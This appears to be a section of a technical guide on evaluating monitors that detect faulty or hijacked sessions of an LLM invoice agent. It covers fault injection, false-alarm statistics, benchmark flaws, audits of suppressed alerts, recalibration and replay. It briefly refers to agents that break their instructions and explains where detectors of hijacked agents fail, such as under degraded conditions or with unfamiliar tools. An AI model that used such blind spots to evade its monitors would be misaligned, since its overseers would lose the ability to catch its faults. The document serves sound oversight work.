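| Second agent | Run another agent on the same account and gateway |

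According to Wilkinghoff and colleagues, most public benchmarks do not vary operating conditions systematically, and those that do usually compare only one original condition with one new one. The researchers also want tests with missing or corrupted evidence, so the company should repeat some sessions with the load reading switched off.

Software for creating such faults already exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a program that can delay a tool or model call, or return a rate-limit error, and then mark the affected step in the trace to give the exact time of the fault. The operator must remove this mark before the monitor reads the trace, or the test will only show that the monitor can find the mark. The operator must also remove the header that the software described in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic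 MCP Faults* adds to its injected replies. For agents that exchange messages, *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compares matched runs with and without communication faults, many of which are too rare or unsafe to wait for in live use.

Injecting faults at a fixed rate per tool step makes longer sessions more likely to contain one. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate this way, using fixed seeds to make runs repeatable. At 10% per call, 72% of invoices that need 12 calls would have at least one fault, compared with 27% of those that need three. The operator should therefore also report results by session length.

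The company has to run the test with its own agent, because agents react differently to the same faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared two agent designs on 20 tasks. After a fault, the simpler design made 1.2 extra tool calls and recovered 81% of the time. The other, which reflects on its failures before trying again, made 1.8 extra calls and recovered 67% of the time. These figures come from only 99 faults, but they show why a retry baseline may not carry over from one agent to another.

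Suppose the company runs 1,000 sessions in each cell, with 200 under each of the five degraded conditions:

| | Normal conditions | Degraded conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sessions | 998 passed, 2 flagged | 992 passed, 8 flagged |
| Faulty sessions | 970 caught, 30 missed | 640 caught, 360 missed |

The monitor classified 3,600 of the 4,000 sessions correctly (90%), but it missed 36% of the faults under degraded conditions, compared with 3% under normal ones. If most of the misses occurred under high load, delay and packet loss, the monitor is probably too tolerant of timeouts.

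A second monitor could have the same 90% accuracy but the opposite weakness, catching 992 of the faulty sessions under degraded conditions but passing only 640 of the acceptable ones. If a slow API affected 20,000 acceptable sessions one morning, this monitor would raise about 7,200 false alarms.

### What to report

Accuracy gives every cell the same weight, although nearly all real sessions are acceptable. The company would learn more from four other results:

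- False alarms per day show how much work the monitor creates.
- Recall at a fixed number of alerts shows how many real problems staff would find if they read, say, the 200 highest-scoring sessions each day.
- Time to detection should run from the first faulty action, not from the end of the session. The company should also report the share of faults caught before the payment leaves.
- Results by context should give the first three separately for each condition in the crossed test.

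*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that break their instructions, scores detectors on when they raise an alert as well as whether they do. Timing matters because two detectors with the same recall can prevent very different amounts of damage. If the same fault affects ten payments in a row, an alert on the first may stop all ten, while an alert on the last stops at most one.

F1 on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in use. If half the sessions are faulty, *R* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

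$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+R+f}$$

At a recall of 90%, cutting *f* from 1% to 0.01% raises F1 only from 0.942 to 0.947. With 10 abnormal sessions among 100,000, the same change raises precision from 0.9% to 47%. F1 can even favour the less useful monitor:

| | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on a balanced set | False alarms per day | Precision in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 90% | 5% | 0.92 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
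| Monitor B | 80% | 0.1% | 0.89 | about 100 | 7% |

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents. In test sets that mixed normal sessions with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the sessions, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Some benchmarks do calculate precision for a stated base rate, but that rate may be much higher than a particular operator's. *StepShield* uses 8.1%, the share of rogue sessions in its test set, and *PreAct-Bench* uses 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious user requests. The language-model judge in *StepShield* has a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, so its precision is about 60% at the benchmark's base rate. At the invoice company's rate of 1 in 10,000, precision would be about 0.2%.

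### How many sessions are enough

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test can still raise many in use. If *n* independent acceptable sessions produce none, the upper 95% confidence limit on the false positive rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a monitor raises no false alarms in a test of 3,000 acceptable sessions, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 0.1%. A monitor with exactly that rate would pass this test about 5% of the time, then raise 100 false alarms a day at the invoice company. To show that the rate is below 0.009%, the level at which about half the alerts would be real, the company would need about 33,000 acceptable sessions without a false alarm.

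The two false alarms among 1,000 acceptable sessions in the crossed test are therefore weak evidence of the true false-alarm rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, or from 24 to 720 false alarms a day. The company can easily improve this estimate by adding recorded sessions that reviewers have confirmed as acceptable. Faulty sessions take more work to create, but recall can be estimated less precisely. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 faulty sessions, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 78% to 97%.

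These calculations assume independent sessions. Three thousand sessions from one quiet morning are weak evidence about the next slow one, and 1,000 copies of the same forged invoice are closer to one test than to 1,000. For conditions that affect everyone at once, the company should count days rather than sessions. Ten busy days without a surge of false alarms are still compatible with surges on up to 26% of busy days.

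An operator should also set a monitor's threshold on one week's sessions and measure the error rates on another's. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which evaluates detectors for injected instructions, reports the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate. It chose each threshold on the same harmless data it used for the test, which favours the detectors, as the paper acknowledges. Its smallest mixed test set has 585 harmless tool outputs, so the 1% threshold there depends on about six of them.

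### Faults in public benchmarks

Public benchmarks can help an operator choose a detector for metrics such as tokens or latency, but for years the most popular ones were unreliable. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined widely used data from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a research group's OMNI collection. They found four faults:

- Many anomalies were trivial. A single line of standard code could find the anomalies in 316 of Yahoo's 367 series. Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each series, so this was not a working detector, but it shows how easy the problems were.
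- Some series had far too many anomalies. In a few from NASA, one continuous anomaly filled more than half of the test data.
- Labels were wrong or arbitrary. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies, and Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved a label just as much.
- Anomalies often came near the end of a series, because many machines run until they fail. A detector that always flagged the last point would do well.

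The usual scoring method, point adjustment, made matters worse by giving a detector credit for a whole anomaly if it flags any moment within it. For example, if 10,000 minutes of data contain one 500-minute fault, a detector that flags 1% of minutes at random has a 99% chance of hitting the fault at least once. Point adjustment then credits it with all 500 minutes against about 95 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.91. Its F1 would be about 0.02 if it were scored minute by minute.

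Recent research has adopted stricter tests. *LEAP* (2026) describes TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark of 1,070 inspected series from 40 datasets. TSB-AD separates the data used for tuning from the data used for final evaluation. The benchmark's main measure is VUS-PR, which averages the area under the precision-recall curve over several tolerances for timing errors, so the result does not depend on one threshold. *PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment and uses TSB-AD because the benchmark corrects inconsistent labels. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) combines TSB-AD with the archive that Wu and Keogh created to replace the older data.

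The new measures can still mislead if researchers report only their best result. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, gave random detectors many attempts on 250 series and counted how often they reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With a single attempt, they succeeded on at most 11% of series under any replacement measure. With the best of 41 attempts, they succeeded on 60% of series under VUS-ROC, a related measure based on the false positive rate, but on only 8% under VUS-PR. On Numenta's data, the figure for VUS-PR was 25%. The study has one author and compares against only six real detectors, but the same problem applies to any operator who tries 41 settings and keeps the best score. The final test should use sessions that nobody used for tuning.

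More realistic data can contain too few labelled incidents to measure recall precisely. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) describes 4.5 months of noisy measurements from seven IBM data centres, with 25 labelled periods based on real incidents. A detector that caught 20 of the 25 would have a recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 93%. Labels can also be subjective. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) warns of this in Numenta's labelled windows, so the ranking of detectors depends partly on who chose the windows.

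These collections contain numerical series, so the company cannot use them to test whether a monitor recognises a diverted payment. Wu and Keogh's methods still help with the company's own test. If a limit of 40 tool calls catches every planted fault, the faults are too easy. The company can make harder ones by changing a single step in a real session, as Wu and Keogh did when they replaced one right footstep with a left one in a recording of someone walking. The best labels for real sessions come from evidence outside the telemetry, such as a supplier's confirmation that its bank details changed.

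### Labels that nobody checked

No one reads most of the alerts that suppression rules close. If the company records these alerts as false, it labels some real problems "harmless" in its data. A detector trained on that data learns to give similar sessions lower scores and raises fewer alerts about them, which makes the suppression rule seem correct.

The company should leave unread alerts unlabelled and review a random sample of them. It should also sample sessions that raised no alert, since the cases the detector missed are among them. Reviewers should not know which group a session came from, because seeing it marked "closed automatically" encourages them to approve it quickly.

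To estimate the number of real cases in a group, the company divides the number found by the share reviewed. Suppose a month has 3 million sessions:

| Group | Sessions | Reviewed | Real cases found | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that staff read | 6,000 | 6,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Alerts closed by a rule | 24,000 | 600 | 3 | 120 |
| No alert, score just below the threshold | 30,000 | 1,500 | 2 | 40 |
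| No alert, lower score | 2,940,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

Before the audit, the company knew of 150 real cases and had no reason to think it had missed any. The audit raised the estimate to 310. The detector flagged about 270 of them, or 87%, but the rule closed 120 of those alerts, so staff saw only 48% of all cases. The company should fix the rule first. When it next trains the detector, it should count each reviewed session from the closed alerts 40 times, because each one represents 40 sessions.

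The estimates are rough. Finding three cases in a sample of 600 is consistent with anywhere from about 25 to 350 real cases among the closed alerts. The estimate in the last row is much more uncertain. Even with no cases found in 3,000 sessions, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, which would mean about 2,900 missed cases. To reduce that upper limit to 30 cases, the company would have to review almost 300,000 sessions.

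Random audits therefore work well for closed alerts, where real cases are fairly common, but poorly for ordinary sessions. For those, the company can automatically compare every ledger entry with the bank's records, follow up suppliers' complaints, and plant faults to measure recall. Planted faults cannot reveal a type of problem that nobody has thought of, so a small random audit is still worthwhile.

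### When to recalibrate

Recalibrating a monitor means rechecking its error rates and, if they have changed, setting new thresholds or retraining the detector. A yearly review is too slow for an agent that changes every few weeks. Participants in NIST's workshops said they struggled to keep up with vendors' releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to repeat |
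|---|---|---|
| New model | The number and order of steps, and the tokens used | The whole crossed test |
| New prompt | The agent's choice of tools, and when it stops | Acceptable sessions first, then faults related to the changed instructions |
| New or changed tool | Calls the detector has never encountered | Sessions that use the tool, after retraining if necessary |
| New workload | The length and type of invoices | Thresholds, using recent sessions |
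| New provider or hosting | Latency, rate limits and sometimes the model's output | The degraded conditions, and the stored test invoices |

Providers don't announce every change, so the company should also run its stored test invoices every day. A lasting change in the number of alerts or in the share of real cases in the random audits is another reason to recalibrate.

After a large change in an agent's tools, the detector that does best today may be the wrong choice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* measures tool coverage, the share of tool calls in a test that use tools from the detector's training data. If four of the invoice agent's 12 calls switch to a new tool, coverage falls to 67%. In the paper's experiments, the detectors' ranking reversed when coverage fell below about 50%. Unknown tools produced inputs that the detectors had not been trained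 to handle. Hiding some of the tool information at random during training largely prevented the reversal.

Even familiar attacks can look different in a new setting. None of the paper's detectors trained on one benchmark, AgentDrift, did better than chance on another, AgentDojo. One of them reached an AUROC of 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo. A detector's high score on one agent is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the agent's replacement.

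After a release, the company should keep the old threshold until it has enough new sessions to set a new one reliably, even if that causes extra false alarms for a few days.

### Comparing detectors on the same traffic

If the company installs a new detector on Monday and alerts fall by a third, the cause could be the detector or a quiet week. Replay removes this uncertainty. The operator feeds the recorded telemetry of the same sessions to both detectors, without repeating any of the agent's actions, and compares their decisions. Here are the results for one week:

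| | New detector raises an alert | New detector raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector raises an alert | 350 | 350 |
| Old detector raises no alert | 150 | 699,150 |

Reviewers can compare the old and new detectors by checking only the 500 sessions that one flagged and the other did not. At ten minutes each, this takes about 83 hours. Suppose they find six real cases among the 350 sessions that only the old detector flagged, and 14 among the 150 that only the new one flagged. The new detector then finds eight more real cases and raises 208 fewer false alarms, or about 30 fewer a day.

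McNemar's test, which Lyu also uses to compare measures on the same series, shows whether such a difference could be due to chance. If the detectors were equally good at finding real cases, each of the 20 cases that only one of them caught would be equally likely to have been caught by either. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would then occur about 12% of the time, so the week's data does not establish that the new detector has better recall. The fall in false alarms, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

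The company should still read the six cases that the new detector missed. If five of them came from busy periods, the new detector may share the weakness of the first monitor in the crossed test, and its better total would hide this. The replay should therefore include a month-end, a release and a morning with a slow API.

A fair replay gives each detector only the information it would have had at the time. If load readings normally arrive a minute late, they must arrive a minute late in the replay too. Replaying a language-model judge also requires the original prompts, which the company may already have deleted. The judge must be run several times because its verdicts can vary.

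Replay cannot show what an agent would have done after a block that never happened, so the company needs a live trial with the test ledger to test a monitor that blocks actions. If the monitor only raises alerts, the company can run the new detector beside the old one for a few weeks and record the new one's alerts without sending them to staff.
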